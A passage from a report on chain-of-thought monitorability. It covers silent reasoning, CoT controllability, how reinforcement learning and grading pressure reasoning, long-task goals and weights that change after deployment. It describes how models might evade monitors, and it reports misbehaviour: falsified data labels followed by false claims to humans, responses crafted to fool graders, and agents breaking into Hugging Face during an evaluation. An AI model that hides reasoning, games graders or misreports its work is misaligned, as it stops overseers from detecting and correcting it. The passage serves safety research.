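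The cause matters because it determines what a developer can do about the problem. If adding loops made the model's reasoning harder to monitor, the developer could remove them, but if the cause is better pretraining, the developer would have to give up some of the model's ability or find another way to monitor it.

### OpenAI's explanation and the critics' reply

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on CoT monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other agents. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made models much more capable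 even when they write no reasoning.

None of these reasons involves architecture. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said the company believed that Astra's decline came from a jump in intelligence, not from architectural changes or direct training pressure on the CoT. OpenAI still treated the decline as serious, and warned in Astra's system card, the safety report published with the model, that similar declines in future models would soon leave the company much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

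Critics reply that the decline was too large for this explanation alone. Capability had been rising for years, so they expected monitorability to fall gradually, but Astra's was well below that trend. They also point out that monitorability fell most in tests where a model's reasoning could count against it, such as those involving destructive actions, and stayed almost perfect in some others. The second point is weak evidence because the tests also differ in how much written reasoning they require.

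If the critics are right, something besides capability changed between Astra and its predecessors. Loops are one candidate, but so are new training data and methods.

### How researchers measure silent reasoning

A model's no-CoT time horizon is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured it in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a joint project of Redwood Research, Aether and two fellowship programmes. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety. They used prompts and limits on the output format to make each model answer without first reasoning in text.

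They then estimated how long each question would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper but no AI model. Human times were already available for some benchmarks, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and asked it for estimates.

Finally, they fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time *t*:

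chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* × ln *t*)),

where *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. The chance is 50% when *t* = e^(*a*/*b*), and that time is the horizon. Suppose a model answers 80% of one-minute questions and 20% of nine-minute questions. Its horizon is three minutes, because three is halfway between one and nine on a logarithmic scale.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across the series, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. The trend goes back to GPT-2, long before anyone reported loops in a leading model, so silent reasoning can evidently grow without loops.

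To check the human times, Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by giving each question to OpenAI's o3-mini eight times, with reasoning allowed, and recording the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could silently answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 reasoning tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days. The growth rate also stayed roughly the same when they used only questions with measured human times. Claude's estimates are therefore unlikely to have produced the trend.

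An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to the period after GPT-4, when most progress came from written reasoning. This is mildly good news for overseers, since models have increasingly relied on written reasoning for the hardest tasks they can do, although a harmful decision could be easy enough to make without it.

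They think three minutes might be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction or to judge whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough to devise a complex long-term plan to gain power. Their median trend reaches about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, which they think would allow much more subversion.

Some of the questions test factual recall, so the horizon doesn't measure reasoning alone. It could also be too low, since reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately and may do badly when forced to.

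### Astra's jump in mathematics

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a similar horizon using only maths problems. Astra's system card reported the estimate as about 30 minutes. AISI then published a fuller study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026). Its abstract reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

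The December estimate for Astra was about 40 minutes, compared with at most six for the models AISI had tested before, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study. These times are for students who do well in maths competitions. They can't be placed on the curve Ward and colleagues fitted, because a strong competitor may need 40 minutes for a problem most people could never solve.

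Still, the jump from six minutes to 40 is about 2.7 doublings, which would take 2.8 years at the average rate in the Redwood series. Even at 246 days per doubling, the fastest rate for any single subject in that series, it would take almost two years. Yet Astra came out in the same year as GPT-5.5. If AISI's estimates are roughly accurate, the critics are right that Astra is far above the historical trend.

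AISI warned in the system card that contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in Astra's training data, might have inflated the estimate. Contamination is especially damaging in this kind of test because a model can recall an answer without reasoning. AISI also had limited time and did not complete its tests of how well monitors could oversee Astra as an agent.

Testing Astra on new questions would settle how much of the jump is real, but outside researchers can't do this because the public has no access to the mode in which Astra answers without reasoning. OpenAI hasn't released that mode because it doesn't consider it worthwhile as a product.

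### How far Astra can control what it writes

Astra also became much better at changing its CoT when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a benchmark for this ability, which it calls CoT controllability. In each of more than 13,000 tasks, the model must solve a problem and follow an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or write in a different style. The score is the share of CoTs that follow the instruction.

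A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't alter its reasoning on request would probably also struggle to alter it for reasons of its own. Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that the 13 models in the original study scored between 0.1% and about 15.4%.

Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessors on CoTs of similar length. In CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The comparison is imperfect because Astra generally uses fewer tokens than Sol, so a 1,000-token CoT from Astra may come from a harder problem.

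The rise began before Astra. The odds of following the instruction grew about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol, then about eightfold from Sol to Astra. Loops introduced in Astra can't explain the earlier increase. OpenAI researchers have reported that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models, so at least part of Astra's increase came after pretraining.

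AISI found that other recent models were also better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI limits the finding to tests with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often models omit content this way in ordinary use.

Controllability would be most dangerous if a model could disguise reasoning that it needed to write down. OpenAI tested this by giving Astra an extra maths problem to solve without alerting a monitor. Astra could solve such problems, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. The monitor was set up to look for irrelevant maths, which made detection easier than it would be in real use. Still, the result supports the working-memory argument that a hard enough task forces a model to write down some of its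 reasoning.

CoT monitoring offers less protection on tasks that need little written reasoning. In some simulated tests, monitors that read only the CoT missed more misbehaviour by Astra than by earlier models. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a further decline with Astra's successor.

### What OpenAI attributes to pretraining

On 10 November 2026, Pachocki and 14 co-authors published OpenAI's fullest account of the causes. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, it covers models from GPT-5 to Astra. They studied how four parts of a model's development affect silent reasoning and controllability, and found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability.

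They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower number means better prediction.

GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set, and OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and a model at 0.8 gives it about 45%. Small gains in prediction can matter because a model often has to work something out to predict the next token. For example, a model that can do a calculation within its layers can predict the last number more easily, so training for better prediction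 also rewards silent reasoning.

OpenAI's figures are a good reply to the critics who think Astra's jump was too sudden. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It then improved rapidly, starting with GPT-5.3. If silent reasoning depends on perplexity, a trend fitted to release dates would have predicted too little silent reasoning for Astra, because several years' worth of pretraining improvement arrived within months.

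Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether silent reasoning in OpenAI's models grew slowly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and much faster afterwards. If it grew steadily through the flat period, something other than perplexity must have contributed.

The flat period might be partly a measurement error. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress if OpenAI didn't correct for it.

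Evidence from outside OpenAI also supports a link with pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiles results in which models with lower perplexity consistently did better without a CoT, and asks all leading companies to publish this relationship for their models. The correlation is strong, but newer models usually differ from older ones in data, size and architecture as well as perplexity.

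### Capability is too broad an explanation

Pretraining and overall capability can change independently. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in December in reply to Pachocki's proposal to limit AI development by perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used, including scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
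|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 far more capable than GPT-4o with almost no change in perplexity. Much of that gain came from learning to reason in text, which gives a monitor more to read. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3 but was less capable overall. If silent reasoning depends mainly on pretraining, GPT-4.5 should outperform o3 when neither can write a chain of thought.

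OpenAI's own evidence supports the claim that better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan agrees that stronger pretrained models can reason more internally and won't necessarily put that reasoning in their CoT. It is therefore too broad to claim that monitorability falls because models grow more capable.

Developers also have some choice in how they reach a given level of capability. OpenAI found in earlier research that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but Инк explains that its longer reasoning takes more computation, which raises costs and makes users wait. A company could accept the expense and delay only for its most dangerous uses.

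### What OpenAI attributes to architecture

In September, OpenAI's researchers said that architectural changes hadn't caused Astra's decline, but in their November study they reported that some architectural changes do improve silent reasoning. Both statements could be true if Astra uses very few loops, which would fit Pachocki's claim that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. draganover also argues that loops can improve silent reasoning more than perplexity would predict.

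The two causes are hard to separate because architecture can also affect perplexity. Developers adopt loops partly because they help a model predict text. Suppose OpenAI compares looped and ordinary models with the same perplexity and finds only a small difference in silent reasoning. That would show that loops have little effect on silent reasoning beyond their effect through perplexity. But if loops were also the reason Astra reached such a low perplexity, their total effect would be larger, and anyone relying on the comparison would attribute part of it to pretraining.

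Results from other companies point to a shared cause. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and Kaplan reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its CoT better than older Claude models. Neither company is known to use loops in these models, so better pretraining or similar training methods seem the more likely cause. But neither has published the models' architectures, so this evidence is only suggestive.

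Better pretraining probably explains a good part of Astra's increase in silent reasoning, since OpenAI's perplexity improved sharply at about the same time. It is much less clear that pretraining explains nearly all of the increase, because the 40-minute estimate may be too high and OpenAI hasn't published enough about Astra's loops for outsiders to estimate their contribution.

### Why both measures are imperfect proxies

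OpenAI describes silent reasoning and controllability as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Both measure what a model can do in tests, but an overseer wants to know what the model's reasoning will reveal in real use.

A model with a long no-CoT horizon may still write out its reasoning. Ward and colleagues point out that some models do this even when they don't need to. Conversely, a model with a short horizon could write a CoT that was useful for the task but revealed nothing about its purpose.

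Skill at solving competition maths problems without visible reasoning may not carry over to planning sabotage. The problems have short statements and definite answers, whereas an agent planning sabotage would have to learn about its surroundings and react to what it found. AISI thinks monitoring remains useful for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires a lot of reasoning, though it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

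Controllability is an even less direct measure. A high score may partly reflect better general instruction-following, which developers want. OpenAI found that models with more control over their CoT weren't always better at evading monitors. A model also needs a reason to hide something, and in the test its only reason is an instruction to do so.

Neither proxy accounts for the strength of the monitor. Kaplan argues that developers can strengthen their monitors as their models grow, which might offset some of the decline in what each CoT contains. The proxies also omit what a monitor can learn from a model's actions. OpenAI reports that monitors reading only Astra's actions did better than they had with its predecessor.

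### A comparison that would separate the causes

To separate the effects of pretraining from those of architecture, a developer could train a looped model and an ordinary one on the same data with the same tokenizer, saving copies of both throughout pretraining. The looped model might reach a given perplexity earlier, so the developer could compare that copy with a later copy of the ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

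The test questions would have to be new, to rule out contamination, and would need human times that researchers had actually measured. They should also require little specialised knowledge, because the later copy of the ordinary model would have read more text. Suppose the four models had these no-CoT horizons:

| | Higher perplexity | Lower perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 6 minutes | 20 minutes |
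| Looped model | 12 minutes | 40 minutes |

In this invented example, better pretraining multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and loops double it, whichever change comes first. Together they raise it from six minutes to 40, and pretraining contributes more. In real results, loops might help a well-trained model far more than a weak one, and then no single number would describe their share of the gain.

The developer should also compare the two models at equal training compute. This comparison would include any improvement in perplexity from the loops, so it would show the full effect of choosing the looped design. If the looped model's advantage in silent reasoning were large at equal compute but small at equal perplexity, the loops would be helping silent reasoning mostly by improving prediction.

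All the models would then go through the same reinforcement learning. Researchers would measure controllability before and after, since OpenAI expects training to affect it most. They would also need to measure monitorability directly, by giving the same monitor each model's CoTs and checking how often it detected a known influence on the answer. They should choose tasks on which the models succeed equally often, so that a difference in ability isn't mistaken for a difference in monitorability.

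OpenAI could test architecture's role in Astra more directly by running the model with fewer loops, if it still works that way, and measuring how far its no-CoT horizon falls. A large fall would make it hard to claim that architecture played little part. A small fall would be less conclusive, because the loops might have shaped what the rest of the network learned during training.

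## What reinforcement learning on long tasks does to reasoning and goals

Pretraining and architecture affect how much a model can work out silently. Reinforcement learning also changes what the model writes, because the chain of thought is part of the behaviour that training strengthens or weakens. Long tasks raise three concerns. The language of the reasoning may drift until people struggle to follow it. The model may learn from grading to leave out of its reasoning whatever lowers its reward. And an agent trained on tasks lasting hours or days may come to pursue results beyond the task, which would be dangerous even if its reasoning stayed readable.

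### How a final reward reaches every step

A model learning to imitate human text gets feedback on every token, so a 1,000-token document provides 1,000 corrections. An odd word choice counts as an error even if the meaning is unchanged.

Long-horizon reinforcement learning provides much less feedback. An agent might write 50,000 tokens and make 200 tool calls before a program checks its work and returns a single number, such as 1 for success or 0 for failure. Nothing in that number identifies the steps that mattered. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and the software gives each attempt a score relative to the others:

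*A* = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

In the simplest version, training then changes the weights in proportion to

*A* × the sum, over every token in the attempt, of the gradient of log *p*,

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, and the gradient is the direction of change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest.

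Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Every token in a successful attempt gets a weight of 1.73, including those in a paragraph about a wrong theory the agent later dropped.

Useless steps turn up about as often in failures as in successes, so training's pushes towards and away from them mostly cancel over many attempts. The pushes towards helpful steps add up, even if the agent took those steps hours before the reward arrived. Training therefore reinforces whatever makes success more likely, whether or not a person would have written it. Developers can add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which preserves some human habits but may slow learning.

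### Why the language of reasoning might drift

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the OpenAI paper behind the company's 2025 monitorability tests, describes reinforcement learning as a search for the chains of thought most useful for solving the task. It gives two reasons why this search could lead away from ordinary language. First, human language could be more compressed, so a model that has limited room for its reasoning, or is penalized for length, gains by packing the same content into fewer tokens. Second, training also pushes useless tokens up and down in probability, and because these pushes cancel only approximately, the leftover noise could slowly change the wording in no particular direction.

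There is some evidence of drift. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research quotes a chain of thought containing the sentence "But we may produce disclaim vantage". He asks whether the model was scheming, which a reader can't tell from the text.

A milder form is clipped prose. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Thinking begins a problem with "We need answer multiple choice", which is easy to follow. In tests summarised in the system card, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but more of the phrases had no clear meaning. It also found preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long exchange, which would matter for agents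 because they spend most of their time in later turns.

None of this shows that reinforcement learning is the cause, since successive models also differ in their pretraining data. Strange wording also does not always hinder oversight. Guan and colleagues measure whether a monitor can work out what the model did, so strange wording lowers their score only if it hides something the monitor needs. One weakness is that their monitors were OpenAI models, which may understand the habits of other OpenAI models better than a person or another company's model would.

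### Pressure on the text

Suppose a grader reads an agent's reasoning, finds the sentence "these tests are too hard, so I'll edit them", and lowers the reward. Training then makes both the cheating and the sentence less likely. But if the grader can recognise the cheating only from the sentence, an agent that cheats without writing it keeps its full reward. This direct pressure on the reasoning can therefore remove the evidence of cheating while the cheating continues.

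OpenAI says it doesn't grade the style or content of the chain of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning. Guan and colleagues nevertheless call this boundary porous, because training can still put pressure on the CoT indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so if graders reward answers for sounding confident and harmless, the reasoning may start to sound that way too. OpenAI's method of teaching safety rules through written reasoning also favors certain content in the CoT before reinforcement learning begins, and that effect could last through a full training run.

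An average over many tests could miss a loss of monitorability in one area. When OpenAI deliberately applied direct pressure against a few topics, monitorability fell in only one of 13 evaluations. Guan and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since accidental pressure in one area might not teach a model to conceal things everywhere.

### How monitorability changed during training runs

To compare a model at different stages of training, researchers need a score that doesn't change merely because the model misbehaves more or less often. Guan and colleagues use

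g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that flags 90% of the cases it should flag and clears 80% of the others has a g-mean² of 0.72, the product of the two rates. A monitor that decides by coin flip scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Unlike many standard scores, g-mean² doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. If 100 runs show the behaviour and 9,900 don't, a monitor that is right 99% of the time on each group raises 198 alarms, half of them false. Its F1, a common measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, is about 0.66, down from 0.99 when the groups are equal in size, while its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

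The tests also need a known right answer for the monitor to find. Some add a hint and measure how much it changes the model's answers. Others use maths and physics problems that experts believe people can solve in only a few ways, and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the CoT. A third group includes impossible coding tasks, where a model can pass the task's own tests only by cheating.

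Guan and colleagues calculated the score at successive points in the training of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both runs, average monitorability rose considerably at first and then mostly held steady, though it dropped noticeably in the middle of the Codex Max run. Changes in the score largely followed changes in the length of the reasoning. Guan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale OpenAI had reached, but stress that this conclusion is based on only two runs.

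During o3's training, monitorability fell on three of the simpler tests, though the averages don't show this. In two of them, the model had probably come to need less reasoning. The third tested whether the model would deliberately underperform. It almost stopped doing so, so the score depended mostly on noise. Guan, Wang and colleagues later published a correction for such noisy cases, along with most of their datasets, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

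Harvard researchers Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found a similar pattern in small models. For *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, they trained two open models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on different kinds of task. They rewarded only correct answers and correct format. The table gives the change in g-mean², averaged over both models.

| Training tasks | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
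|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except following instructions | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers took the best result from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be partly luck. The differences between kinds of task are more informative. After the larger model had trained on the other three kinds, 600 more steps of instruction-following training raised its peak score from 0.54 to 0.64. But when the researchers trained that model only on science, it became much harder to monitor on code.

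Monitorability didn't simply rise with ability, and in some subjects it fell as the models' answers improved. Gains in monitorability came with more uniform outputs and more attention to the prompt, but not with answers that depended more on the reasoning. A model may therefore have become more likely to mention a hint without the rest of its chain of thought becoming a better record of how it reached the answer.

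### Accidental grading in released models

OpenAI built a system to detect training on chains of thought (CoTs), ran it on past training runs, and found that graders had been able to read the CoTs of several models it had already released. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of the mistake. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the CoT in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

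OpenAI concluded that the grading probably did little harm. It found that access to the CoT had no easily measured effect on the rewards the graders gave, and that g-mean² stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and saw no difference in the score. It didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking to make the same comparison.

These checks make a large, general loss of monitorability unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against a small or narrow one. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood considers a hypothetical case in which the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of those, or 15 of every million attempts overall, and the grader marked it down only there. The average reward would hardly have changed, and neither would a score based on tasks unrelated to such goals, yet the model could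 have learned to stop mentioning them. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that this was unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons.

Small effects are hard to dismiss because the training run is so large. Graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out that the CoT changed 1% of the scores. If the whole run had ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this could be more training than almost all published research on how quickly pressure damages a CoT has used.

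OpenAI ran experiments on that question. All but one of them applied pressure to more samples than the mistake had affected in any released model, and the properties studied did not change substantially. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. Nobody tested rare admissions of bad goals, which might respond to pressure at a different rate.

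The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the discovery would otherwise have caused, and put the chance that the models had learned to suppress such admissions at roughly 3%. Even if they had, a model would probably still reveal a harmful plan it had to work out in writing. The bigger problem would be losing early evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals. Later models trained on its output might also inherit the problem. Redwood says inherited habits and spillover from graded answers may well matter more than this small amount of direct grading. That seems right, because both can affect far more of a model's training.

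### Why controllability fell in one case and rose in another

The March 2026 study that introduced CoT controllability had a reassuring result about reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, the controllability score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model, fell more than tenfold during training.

The models usually understood the instructions they were breaking. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes GPT-5.2 using a forbidden word, noticing, and writing "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already". The same models followed 37.8% to 69.3% of comparable instructions about their final answers. The Decoder also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 36.1% for control over its reasoning. That is well above the 15.4% maximum OpenAI reports for "current" frontier models, which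 presumably excludes Claude 3.7 because it was already a year old. OpenAI acknowledged it didn't know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low.

In Astra, it rose during reinforcement learning instead of staying low or falling. OpenAI is fairly confident that significant direct grading of the chain of thought didn't cause the rise.

The two results may differ because the models were trained on different tasks. The OLMo model was trained on maths, where the reward depends only on the answer, so following instructions about style earns nothing. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* reports that models often become worse at following a user's instructions after reasoning-oriented training, especially in long outputs. Astra was presumably trained on a much broader mixture of tasks, in which following instructions often decides whether an attempt succeeds, and it could have learned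 to follow instructions in its reasoning as well.

Very little practice may be enough for that. In work published by METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) trained four open models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions, and the models' average score on a separate set of tests rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Companies are unlikely to train for this on purpose, but small changes elsewhere in training might have a similar effect. OpenAI's own scores rose from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and Nishimura-Gasparian notes that the company seemed at least slightly unsure why.

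Fixed habits may also account for part of the low scores. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found that two open models with 32 billion parameters began their reasoning with "Okay" more than 99% of the time. Instructions made suitable openings more likely, but never likely enough to replace "Okay". When the reasoning did start suitably, the models could often keep following the instruction. Reinforcement learning tends to make outputs more uniform, so it could strengthen such a habit in one model, while a broader mixture of tasks might weaken it in another.

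Another possible explanation is that Astra had more freedom in what it wrote. OpenAI found that controllability rose with the ability to solve problems without a CoT. A small model needs its written steps to reach the answer, so an instruction about those steps interferes with the work. If a model can solve the problem without writing out the steps, it can write almost anything without losing reward. This explanation is compatible with the one about training tasks, and both seem more plausible than a general rule that reinforcement learning raises or lowers controllability.

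A rise in controllability does not always weaken oversight. Van Deventer and colleagues compared 12 models and found that those good at adding material to their reasoning or changing its style were often bad at leaving things out, with an average correlation of −0.29 between the two kinds of ability. Adding and restyling mostly went with better monitorability, while leaving things out often went with worse. An average across both kinds of ability can therefore mislead. This distinction does little to reduce concern about Astra, because OpenAI saw increases across all eight types of instruction it tested.

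Reasoning length helps connect these results with the earlier ones on monitorability. OpenAI attributes most of Astra's lower CoT monitorability to shorter reasoning that often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap between Astra and its predecessor narrows when their CoTs are equally long, although it persists in two of the test environments. Reinforcement learning probably made o3 easier to monitor while teaching it to reason at greater length. The same kind of training could make a model harder to monitor if it can earn the reward with a few lines of reasoning, particularly if longer reasoning is penalized.

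### Whether long tasks produce long-term goals

Suppose an agent is trained to keep a website running for a week and is rewarded if the site is still up on Sunday. It might acquire the goal of keeping the site up until Sunday, or of keeping it up indefinitely. Both goals lead to the same reward, so the reward alone can't determine which one the agent learns. Training on long tasks also reinforces skills that are useful for almost any lasting goal, such as making plans, keeping resources in reserve and recovering from setbacks.

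Hobbhahn told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that if an AI system has a misaligned goal and is sufficiently smart, it "should at least consider scheming as a strategy". It could behave as its developers want until it had what it needed, and then pursue its own goal. An agent that cared only about the current task would have much less reason to do this, since it would gain nothing from waiting. Training on longer tasks would therefore be dangerous if it produced agents that cared about results far in the future.

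The argument has several steps, and any of them could fail. Training would have to give the agent a goal that lasts beyond the task and conflicts with what the developer wants. The agent would also have to understand that revealing the goal would lead the developer to correct it, and be capable enough to keep hiding it. Hobbhahn's point supports the step from a misaligned goal to scheming, but it doesn't establish how often long training would produce such a goal.

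Researchers disagree about how much the length of training tasks matters. In the discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant describes a ten-year-old with a 30-year career plan, which is longer than the child has been alive. The participant was talking about future systems that learn more as brains do, and expressly excluded the way today's language models are trained. If the comparison also applies to today's models, keeping training tasks short would not guarantee short-term goals. In an exchange under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a sceptic about AI risk concedes that "you might well get agency", possibly of a broad kind, if a system reasons at length and is trained on results for an extremely long time. But the sceptic doesn't accept that disaster would follow by default.

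There is little direct evidence on how task length affects a model's goals. No published experiment appears to have trained copies of one model on tasks of different lengths and then measured how far ahead their goals reached. Developers have mostly seen models take an interest in their score on the current task. While monitoring OpenAI's training runs, Guan and colleagues found a few final responses that seemed designed to fool the model grading them. Astra's system card tracks how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. Such behaviour is a problem for oversight, but an agent could do all of it without caring about anything after the grade. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in an evaluation, so the incident doesn't settle whether they had goals that would outlast the evaluation.

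The newest tests don't show hidden goals becoming more common. In a replay of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research tested both models in a simulated research task on the welfare of AI systems. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. When questioned after a falsification, however, it sometimes repeated the false claim to a human or withheld a correction.

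An agent with a long-term goal and a reason to hide it would also try to do well on such tests. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of Apollo's samples that it might be under evaluation. Apollo had three days for the work and could read the chain of thought on two of them. It doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

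## Agents whose weights change after release

Apollo Research's findings about GPT-6 Astra are uncertain, but they stay relevant for as long as people use the weights Apollo tested. If an agent's weights change as it learns on the job, test findings may stop applying to it. Its developer may have tested it thoroughly and trained it only on well-chosen tasks, then released it into work where customers supply both the tasks and the rewards.

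Mistakes also become harder to correct. Overseers can delete harmful advice from an agent's notes, but nobody knows how to remove it reliably from the weights, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026).

### How experience becomes a weight change

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers continual learning as a service. A company connects its agent to the system with one line of code. The system saves each attempt the agent makes, a checking program scores it, and a separate chip trains the model on a sample of the saved attempts. The system then loads the new weights while the agent keeps working.

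A deployed agent usually gets only one attempt at each task, so GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem, doesn't suit this setting. CLaaS uses methods that can learn from one attempt, such as self-distillation. The software shows the model written feedback on its attempt, measures how the feedback changes the probability of each token, and trains the model to give those new probabilities without the feedback.

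CLaaS leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights. The software adds the adapter's output to that of the original weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. A typical adapter for it might consist of two tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. An operator can restore the model that testers examined by removing the adapter.

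By the time training uses a saved attempt, the model may already have changed. The software corrects for this with a ratio:

ratio = probability the current model gives a token / probability the earlier version gave it.

If the earlier version gave a token a 10% chance and the current one gives it 15%, the ratio of the current probability to the earlier one is 1.5. If the attempt went well and the ratio is above a set limit, such as 1.2, training on that attempt no longer raises the token's probability. This limits how much one old attempt can change the model, but it doesn't limit the total change over thousands of updates.

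Neural networks also tend to overwrite old abilities as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, which *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) describes as keeping some examples from every earlier task and mixing them into the new training data. CLaaS also uses replay, but mainly to learn more from each recent attempt before discarding it.

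Researchers differ on how serious forgetting still is. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* treats it as less of a problem than it was, because large models have more capacity and developers can use adapters and replay. But Fallah and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which larger models forgot more. Developers therefore can't count on size to protect what a model learned before release, including its safety training.

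### What the experiment with CLaaS found

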